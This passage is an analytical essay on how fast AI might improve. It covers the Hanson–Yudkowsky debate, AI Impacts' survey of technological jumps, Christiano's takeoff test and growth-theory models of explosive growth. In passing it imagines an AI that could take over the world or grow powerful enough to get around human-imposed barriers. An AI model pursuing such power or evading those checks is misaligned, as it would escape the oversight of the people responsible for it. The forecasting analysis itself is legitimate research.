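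In "Underconstrained Abstractions", his main reply, Yudkowsky argued that several different concepts can fit the same history very well. Moore's law, for example, might describe progress as a function of time, of exponentially growing investment with diminishing returns, or of research done by people thinking at human speed. It is hard to tell from the historical record which account is right, because budgets grew as time passed and human brains stayed the same. But the accounts give different forecasts once machines do the research.

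His example from growth economics was a theory in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If ideas combine in threes, then N ideas allow

N! / (3! × (N − 3)!)

combinations, which is 161,700 for a hundred ideas and about 166 million for a thousand. There are soon far more possibilities than people can explore, so growth depends on the number of explorers. Yudkowsky pointed out that only this last step affects the forecast. Data that fit the model support the claim that there are more ideas than people to exploit them, but they do not show that ideas really combine in threes. Researchers can therefore test a model for decades without testing the part on which a new use of it depends.

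Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky's argument meant that growth economics was useless as a source of concepts, or that it was no better than any other source. Yudkowsky did not establish either claim, and his own concepts had even less data behind them. But he did show that a model's long record of success may not carry over when something that had always been constant begins to change.

### Researchers who run a hundred times faster

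Yudkowsky illustrated the objection by asking whether chips would have improved at the same pace after 1970 if computers had by then been able to run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson pointed to a 1998 paper of his that applied a standard growth model to machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that its machine workers became cheaper over time but never faster than people, and that it treated improvements in computers as coming from outside the model.

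Hanson explained that the simplest economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. In such a model, a hundred times as many researchers are equivalent to the same researchers thinking a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who has managed software projects knows the two are not equivalent, because adding people can't speed up some kinds of work. He argued that the owner of much faster computers could choose between more researchers and faster ones, so the benefit had to be at least as large as if time ran a hundred times faster.

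A model with a single labour term must predict the same output from a hundred times as many researchers as from the original team thinking a hundred times faster, though the two could differ greatly. Suppose researchers duplicate one another's work so much that their output rises only with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many would then produce ten times as much, while the faster team might do a century's work in a year. Data on human researchers would not reveal the mistake, because their thinking speed has hardly varied.

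Yudkowsky's minimum of a hundredfold is also wrong, because faster thinking does not speed up experiments or deliveries, the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad later emphasised. The same omission affects a question Yudkowsky had asked years earlier. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research? The simplest answer is that each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would occur within three years. By 2008 he found this reasoning "horrifyingly naive".

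Suppose instead that three of the original eighteen months are factory work that no amount of thinking can shorten. The doublings then take 18 months, 10.5, 6.75 and so on, but never less than three. Computing power would eventually grow sixteenfold a year, but it would not reach infinity in a finite time. The historical trend in chips would not have revealed that Hanson's model left out the speed of thought or that the simple version of Yudkowsky's left out factory time.

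Yudkowsky then asked how many new terms an economist could add to an old equation before it became "unvetted". He warned that without a stated criterion, people would apply the label only to models whose conclusions they disliked. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number. He told another reader that vetting is a matter of degree, and so is the distance between a new application and the cases in which researchers tested a concept. He saw no cutoff beyond which a model became worthless, and said a forecaster should become less confident as that distance grew.

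That is a sensible answer, but it means Hanson could not dismiss a model for having a speed term. It also lowers the confidence his own models deserve, because economists have tested growth theory mostly on economies run by people, and an economy of machine workers would be very different.

### Reference class tennis

The argument about models was also about which past events resemble self-improving AI. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky complained that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and AI nearly settles the question in advance. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from what it does to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky argued that choosing which cases belong together already requires some causal reasoning of the second kind, so an outside view depends on an inside view that its user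 may not have noticed.

Hanson replied that his concepts came from decades of research on economic growth. This is true of ideas such as growth rates and returns to scale, but less true of growth modes, a category he constructed himself. Growth economists had not established that the spread of human hunters and the rise of steam-powered industry were events of the same kind.

Yudkowsky called the problem "reference class tennis" and described it in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted that the outside view works for students predicting when they will finish an essay, because each new essay resembles the old ones about as closely as the old ones resemble each other. He argued that nothing comparable exists for self-improving AI. Hanson classed it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky, if forced to choose, would class it with the origin of life and the arrival of human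 designers. Another writer had classed it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly always failed. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that their class had been the right one.

Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion with one extrapolation. He argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded their concepts are. In a 2013 post, he defended his position more carefully. He wrote that many dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, but the growth rate has jumped and stayed high only three times. He concluded that one more factor, such as the ability of AIs to redesign themselves, is unlikely to cause another jump unless what we know about growth suggests that this factor is special.

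If "many dozens" means sixty, the record implies a 5% chance for a new factor. But that figure depends on how finely one divides history, since writing, printing and the telegraph could count as three factors or as one. The exception for special factors matters more, because Hanson himself had argued that machines able to replace human labour would affect nearly the whole economy. His method therefore readily allows for a dramatic speed-up, but makes it unlikely that one small project would achieve it alone.

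### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky later tried to put the dispute in a form that evidence could settle. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) examines how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. It introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, where k was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron eventually produced. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one.

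Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

| Returns | Argument for them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power | Self-improvement fizzles out |
| k slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually across the economy |
| k well above 1 | Evolution reached human intelligence without exponentially rising effort | One AI improves explosively |

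In the first case, suppose a million units of work return only their logarithm, which is 6 in base ten. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the return to 6.000003, so the process stops almost at once. Yudkowsky said the middle view was roughly Hanson's, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this.

The reactor also shows why k alone doesn't determine the speed of growth. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to sustain it, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons in both cases, and only the length of a generation differs. An AI that improves by editing its own software might have very short generations. One that needs a new chip factory, or a new training run lasting months,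 could have the same k and still take years to pull ahead.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed returns and say which historical observations would rule them out. This meets Hanson's demand for testing without requiring every concept to come from economics. It also draws on the Lucas critique, a warning from within economics that a relationship found in past data may break down when people change the conditions behind it. But Yudkowsky left how to measure these returns as an open problem, so his proposal clarified the disagreement more than it resolved it.

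### How the predictions have fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about many developments that would come before any takeoff, and the outcomes of several are now fairly clear. Hanson did badly on Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In 2008 he admired it and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Modern systems learned from ordinary text, without Cyc. Hanson also thought that computer copies of human brains were somewhat more likely to come first than AI that people program directly, but such copies are still far off.

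Yudkowsky's forecast about hardware was poor. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's if someone wrote the right program. Such a program may still be possible, but AI did not develop that way. Hanson's 2011 view was much closer to what happened. Progress came largely when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods on a larger scale. Better algorithms have recently mattered nearly as much as computing power, so Yudkowsky's mistake was to think that they could account for nearly all the progress.

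Hanson was also right that designs would converge. He had observed that new technologies, such as cars, usually begin in many forms before most makers settle on one. Most leading AI systems now use variants of the transformer, a type of neural network, and an improvement found in one laboratory often works in others. Learned knowledge is harder to transfer than methods. Engineers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but this generally works only if both began from the same partly trained model. Developers still train many systems largely from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

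He was closer to right about how general AI would be. He argued that human-like performance in a field such as biological research would require a mind that could also learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. A single language model can now program, translate and prove theorems. Yudkowsky later conceded that such systems had become general much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate.

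The evidence is mixed on how much AI depends on accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design can do without what people have learned. Hanson considered it weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Language models support Hanson more strongly, since they are far more general than a Go program and learned from vast amounts of human writing.

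Hanson's tested concepts did well on the kinds of questions economists usually study, such as whether competitors converge on similar designs and copy one another's improvements, but he still made a bad bet on Cyc. Yudkowsky's untested concepts did better on what a mind must be like to do human work. This record somewhat supports Hanson's method, but neither man's successes show how fast an AI will improve once it does most of its own research.

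Yudkowsky said what would count against him on that question. He thought it possible but unlikely that programmers would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement. But by his analysis, they should not be able to continue smoothly past the level of a very smart human without setting off an explosion. He expected the real takeoff to begin around the point where an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

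So far, AI has developed much more like the case Yudkowsky thought unlikely than like a machine in a basement. Large companies have released a series of improved systems, where competitors using similar methods can see them. Those systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the test he described is beginning. If they take over nearly all of that research and progress remains steady and spread across several companies, his central prediction will have failed.

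## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

Yudkowsky expected one AI to leap far ahead of the rest of the world, and Hanson thought that very unlikely. Looking at how often other technologies have made sudden leaps can give a rough idea of the odds. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, set out to find such leaps and estimate how common they are. By its last major update, in April 2020, it had found ten events that each put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

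### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website, and image searches for graphs with a sudden rise. For each case they took up, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the size of the largest ship, and gathered historical records of it. They then worked out how long the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate:

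jump in years = (new value − last value) / yearly progress − years since the last record.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses doublings instead of units.

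AI Impacts calls a jump *large* if it is worth at least a hundred years of progress, and ignores jumps worth less than ten. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. That judgement is subjective, but without it the list would include many jumps that are only noise. The data on book production, for example, have one point every fifty or hundred years, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the trend by chance.

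Nuclear weapons are a good example of how the calculation works. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compares explosives by how much TNT it would take to do the same job as a given weight of them. Over about a thousand years, the best figure rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 reached about 4,500. The old trend amounted to two doublings in a thousand years, or one every 500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes

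log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings,

or nearly 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts' own figure is about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend had been a straight line, rising by 0.0015 a year, the bomb would have been three million years early.

The jump is enormous on either assumption, so it is reasonable to call it robust. But it is a jump in explosive power per unit of weight. Nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to produce the same explosion, so a graph of cost might show no jump.

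AI Impacts measured the effect of penicillin, a famous breakthrough, by US deaths from syphilis and found no ten-year jump in the trend. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked nearly as well in patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage was that its treatment was much less unpleasant, which death rates reflect only indirectly. AI Impacts also found no ten-year jump in the two AI trends it checked, chess ratings and errors in image recognition.

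### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The April 2020 version of AI Impacts' main page covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Grace's account, published a day later, gives 37 trends at the start and 38 in its summary. According to the main page, 20 of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. It counts 88 jumps in all, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. A single event can cause jumps in several trends, so those 14 came from only ten events:

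| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
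| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because people suggested these technologies when they suspected a jump, and AI Impacts deliberately picked promising ones. The 32% figure (12 trends out of 38) is therefore not the chance that a given technology will jump.

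The count also depends on what the researchers measured. *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a message of 140 characters, a length AI Impacts chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The first cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took around nine days to cross. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, the ship was faster, so the 2,085-year jump disappears.

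The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships. But those ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that. The hyperbola would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, but nobody built a larger ship until about forty years after the *Great Eastern*.

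Early records are often too thin to establish a trend. Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in crossing speed, although the data before it go back only one year. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, perhaps only because nobody has found records of the machines in between. AI Impacts left all three out of its list of ten jumps. More recent data have problems too. In January 2023 AI Impacts added a note to its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) saying that the paper contained uncorrected errors, but that these probably didn't affect its finding of no jumps. Grace would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three jumps.

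Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate also makes them much harder to find in fast technologies than in slow ones. Before 1945, a 15% improvement in explosives equalled a century of progress. In a technology that doubles every year, a century of progress is a factor of 10³⁰, and a sudden thousandfold improvement equals only about ten years. So the lack of century-long jumps in a fast-moving modern field is very weak evidence that it progresses smoothly.

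### Sempere's survey

For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted a list that had not been compiled with jumps in mind, and took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had probably jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, seemed to have made big jumps, including aviation, printing and radar. Sempere assumed that a third of these twelve would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, which gives four of the 50, or 8%, and rounded this to 10%.

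A researcher from AI Impacts checked this assumption against the cases both projects had examined. Of seven technologies that Sempere thought had made big jumps, AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. At that rate, about five of Sempere's twelve technologies would have made such jumps, so 10% seems reasonable, although seven cases is a very small sample. The weaker part of the survey is the original judgement about each technology, which one person made mostly from Wikipedia articles.

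Sempere also estimated a yearly rate of big jumps. Among the technologies that had one, excluding printing, the first came an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This implies a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and 0.1% for a technology chosen at random. AI Impacts' trends also averaged 0.1% a year, but the agreement is partly luck. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, which raises its rate, but some cover thousands of years in which little happened, which lowers it.

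On Sempere's figures, a random technology has slightly less than a 2% chance of a large, robust jump in the next twenty years. For AI, Sempere raised the two inputs to 30% and 2% a year, which makes the chance about 10%. Most of that 10% comes from Sempere's general forecasting experience and very little from the survey. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for expecting a large jump in AI convincing enough to go above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it considers the question open. These rates cover jumps at any stage of a technology's development, whereas a sudden takeoff requires one at about the time AI reaches human level.

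### What caused the jumps

Some of the ten jumps happened because a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping until 1919. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the first non-stop crossing added sixteen years of ordinary progress in aviation to the Atlantic speed record at once.

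The ballistic missile is an even clearer case, because its range depends on its speed. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that requires the least speed, travels over the ground at

√(g × R / 2),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the range. For 1,600 miles, this is about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. The previous record in AI Impacts' data, set by an aeroplane in 1945, was 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic therefore had to beat the record by a factor of more than twenty. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

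Physicists had reason to think nuclear weapons might be possible, although no one could have predicted them from the earlier trend in explosives. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within a year physicists had warned President Roosevelt that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. They knew that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than chemical bonds and that a chain reaction might release it. They didn't know whether a bomb would work, and estimates of the first one's power varied widely up to the test.

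Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. That temperature jumped in the 1980s, although a forecaster relying on established theory would have had good reason to expect no jump. Physicists took the leading theory, from 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached that limit, and the next year another ceramic worked above 90 kelvin.

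Other jumps needed no breakthrough. The German army's Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles high to hit Paris from 75 miles away. It was inaccurate and its shells were small, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have been built largely because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and its holds were never full. These cases suggest that a measure is more likely to jump if few people had been trying to improve it.

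That suggestion fits the broader data. Features of products, such as size, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. The six trends that came closest to measuring what a product was for had only two jumps in total, neither large.

A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking.

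### Christiano's test and Yudkowsky's reply

Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts observed that the first version of a new technology is nearly always poor. The first transatlantic steamship was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic ended in a crash landing. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Urgency, secrecy and a shortage of material led the Manhattan Project to solve many practical problems before it tested anything.

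Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, based a forecast on a related idea in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. If investors would pay a given sum for an AI that could take over the world, it should have been worth paying half as much six months earlier for one that could only transform it. Economic growth should therefore speed up before the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano made the forecast testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year, faster than any growth in world output on record.

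*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple calculation. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, total output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because the total then goes from 1 + 1 to 1 + 3. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output, so the total has risen from about 1.01 to 2. With even slight growth in human output, the economy has already doubled in four years and passes the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by about an eighth over the previous four years, plus ordinary growth, so the economy would fail the test.

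The historical record mostly favours Christiano. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) looks for times when world output doubled without having first doubled over a period up to four times as long. It finds one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. In the industrial revolution, the slower doubling came first. The ancient figures come mostly from De Long and are very uncertain, so the two exceptions may not be real, but the later data are more reliable.

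When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker versions of a technology come first but denied that they need to have much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that no currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and got a tenth of its transactions. He then returned to his example of the nuclear reactor, where a tiny change determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

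Yudkowsky also thought that world output was a poor indicator of the change. Designing a vaccine can take a day, while testing and approval take much longer, so a better designer would barely speed up delivery. An AI that could build houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them. He expected output to stay close to its usual trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around such barriers, by which time it could be too late for economic statistics to matter.

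Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI as useful as they can. He expected them to spend so much on it that few cheap, sudden improvements would be left. Once AI contributed as much to research as people did, its impact might take a year to double, then six months, then three. He conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up research and that later changed.

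The survey of past jumps gives some support to both Christiano and Yudkowsky. It found few jumps in the measures people care about most, which fits Christiano's claim that heavy investment smooths progress. But a technology that is nearly good enough can still be useless for a particular purpose. For example, an aeroplane with nine-tenths of the range needed to cross the Atlantic non-stop could not have carried anyone across. Nuclear weapons also support Yudkowsky's point about output, because they increased the power of explosives by thousands of years' worth of progress without any comparable jump in the world economy. Christiano's test is therefore good for judging forecasts of economic growth but poor for judging how suddenly AI might become dangerous.

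In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants, then barely useful, would improve step by step until they greatly sped up programming. They have, and they now write much of the code at the companies that build AI. World output is still growing by only a few percent a year, as Yudkowsky expected. That isn't yet evidence against Christiano's view, because in the calculation where AI output triples each year, AI adds only about 2.5 percentage points to growth in the first of the four years before the one-year doubling begins.

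## Explosive growth derived from economic growth theory

Christiano assumed that AI able to replace workers would speed up the whole economy. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output rises over decades, gives reasons to expect this. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the theory to estimate the chance that world output will grow by more than 30% in at least one year before 2100. Tom Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI this century at nearly 80%. Davidson asked whether economics gave good grounds for rejecting such a high figure and concluded that it didn't.

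### Why growth has been steady

A country that doubled its factories and workers could double its output with the ideas it already had, because any number of factories can use the same design. If its technology also improved, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns. An economy in which extra output leads to more machines, people and ideas should therefore grow faster and faster, as Kremer argued it did for most of history. After about 1880, extra output in the richest countries still led to more machines, but it no longer led to a larger population, and so to more workers and researchers.

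Kremer found evidence that larger populations produce more ideas. Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island had no contact with one another for thousands of years. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BC. A perfect match would occur by chance only 1 time in 120. But Eurasia also seems to have started with plants and animals better suited to farming, so population may not be the whole explanation.

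Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress at a given moment, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology improves. Technology grows at a steady rate only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which means that

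growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S.

The ratio λ/β is the *return to research*, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that research productivity in the United States halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double that often to maintain the same growth. The paper's figures imply a return of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. If λ is 1, β is then 3.1, and each time technology doubles, the next 1% improvement takes more than eight times as much research. If research effort doubles every 13 years, technology doubles about every 40 years, which is growth of about 1.7% a year.

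On this theory, steady growth requires ever more researchers. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains recent steady growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, so the theory implies that income growth will slow too, unless something other than people can do the research.

Many rival theories produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. For example, if β were zero, a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth, but growth would fade if β were slightly higher and explode if it were slightly lower. Davidson discusses one theory that avoids this problem, in which new firms keep forming and spread research more thinly, but it also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Growth theory therefore gives little reason to think that growth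 of 2% a year is permanent.

### When output can buy researchers

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better software lets a fixed stock of computers run proportionally more AI researchers. S then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

If λ exceeds β, growth speeds up as technology improves. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and initial growth of 5% a year, the growth rate doubles each time technology quadruples. The first quadrupling takes 20 years, the next takes ten and the one after that takes five, so the formula gives an infinite level of technology in year 40. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and the same initial growth, each quadrupling halves the growth rate, and successive quadruplings take 40, 80 and 160 years.

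Growth in this loop accelerates only if the return to research is above 1, and Bloom's figure for the whole economy is 0.32. That looks fatal to Davidson's argument, but people can also reinvest output in machines and, once AI can replace workers, in labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, show that growth accelerates if

λ/β + d > 1,

where d is the percentage by which output rises when every input that money can buy rises by 1%.

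Today, money can buy more machines but not a larger population, so d is only about 0.3. Suppose, generously, that research effort keeps pace with output. A 1% rise in output then eventually leads to a further 0.3% through investment in machines and 0.32% through research, or 0.62% in total. That leads to another 0.38%, and the increases keep shrinking. If AI can do all human work, money can buy labour too, and d rises to about 1. A 1% rise then leads to a further 1.32%, then 1.74%, and growth accelerates. With Bloom's figure, growth accelerates whenever d is above 0.68, so it would still do so if some scarcity of land or energy kept d slightly below 1.

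The argument needs AI to produce goods as well as ideas. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed an economy in which machines do all the research while people still produce the goods. Research then rises only in proportion to technology, as in the example with λ = 0.5, and growth slows if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom's figures suggest. Davidson replied that automated researchers could probably work out how to automate production. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about robotics, not a result of growth theory.

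### Estimates for software

An explosion confined to software would need no factories or robots, but it would also have to do without the help of d, so the return to software research has to exceed 1. In 2021 Davidson cited figures that imply returns of about 5 for computer hardware and nearly 7 for machine-learning software, if λ is 1. Newer estimates for software are much lower. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds one for AI research and compares it with earlier ones:

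| What researchers measured | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI research | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (two estimates) | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several software fields | none given | 1–4 |

The figure for AI research comes from two growth rates. The computing power needed to perform a given task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI laboratories has grown nearly 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms, 0.92/0.86, gives a return of 1.07, so each doubling of research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the feedback loop. Experiments need computing power as well as staff, so research input may have grown faster than staff alone. If it grew threefold a year, the return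 would be only 0.84, too low to sustain the loop.

Nobody knows exactly which inputs to count. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain that a researcher studying computer chess could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs, and that the narrower group can grow far faster in a new field. They add that perhaps no available measure of research fits the data significantly better than assuming research has no effect. *GATE* (2025), which describes the Epoch AI model with the highest growth forecast, uses a default return of 1.25 but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in how quickly software research gets harder.

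Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* nevertheless concludes that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. If so, the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without new computers. Tadepalli is more cautious, because running more copies of a system doesn't help with tasks it can't do. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over the remaining research tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw each uncertain number from a range of plausible values. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability, since the figure depends on the ranges chosen. The simulations are more useful for showing where the uncertainty lies, and nearly half of it comes from how fast efficiency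 is improving.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects to the equation itself. The equation implies that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to find, install and test improvements one after another. Better ways of dividing up the work can raise this limit. The usual result holds if these methods improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, but if they improve more slowly, the explosion may come later or not at all.

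Trammell's objection is an example of the problem Yudkowsky raised against Hanson, that past data can't test the part of a model that has never mattered before. Human researchers have usually been too scarce for this limit to matter much, so the historical return is little evidence of where the limit lies. A return above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion.

Growth in the rest of the economy may also speed up software research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result assumes that AI can do all software research.

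AI already helps with AI research, and progress at some laboratories has accelerated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this kind of feedback loop, which most technologies arguably have, from self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue even if staff and computing power stopped growing. The laboratories have been adding both very quickly, so their recent progress can't show that acceleration would continue without that growth.

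### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-third chance that it would then cause such growth. Multiplying these gives the main conclusion, a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century. In an appendix, Davidson gives a less cautious estimate of about 30% by 2100. Davidson also thought it plausible that growth would stagnate, and considered slowing growth the most likely outcome without such AI.

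Most economists would have called even 10% far too high. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and didn't mention advanced AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at only about six out of ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu went further than Davidson, arguing that growth could become explosive even if technology stopped improving, because an economy could build more AI workers. They estimated that building an AI system able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000 in computing hardware and electricity. At that price, an economy that invested about 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year. This result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the brain's computing power by Davidson's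 colleague Joe Carlsmith, 10¹⁵ operations per second, which lies between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. If the true figure is ten times higher, the economy would have to invest its entire output. Falling hardware prices would gradually offset the increase, but the calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. Erdil and Besiroglu also argued that rapid automation could raise output enough to make growth explosive for a while, even if it later returned to normal.

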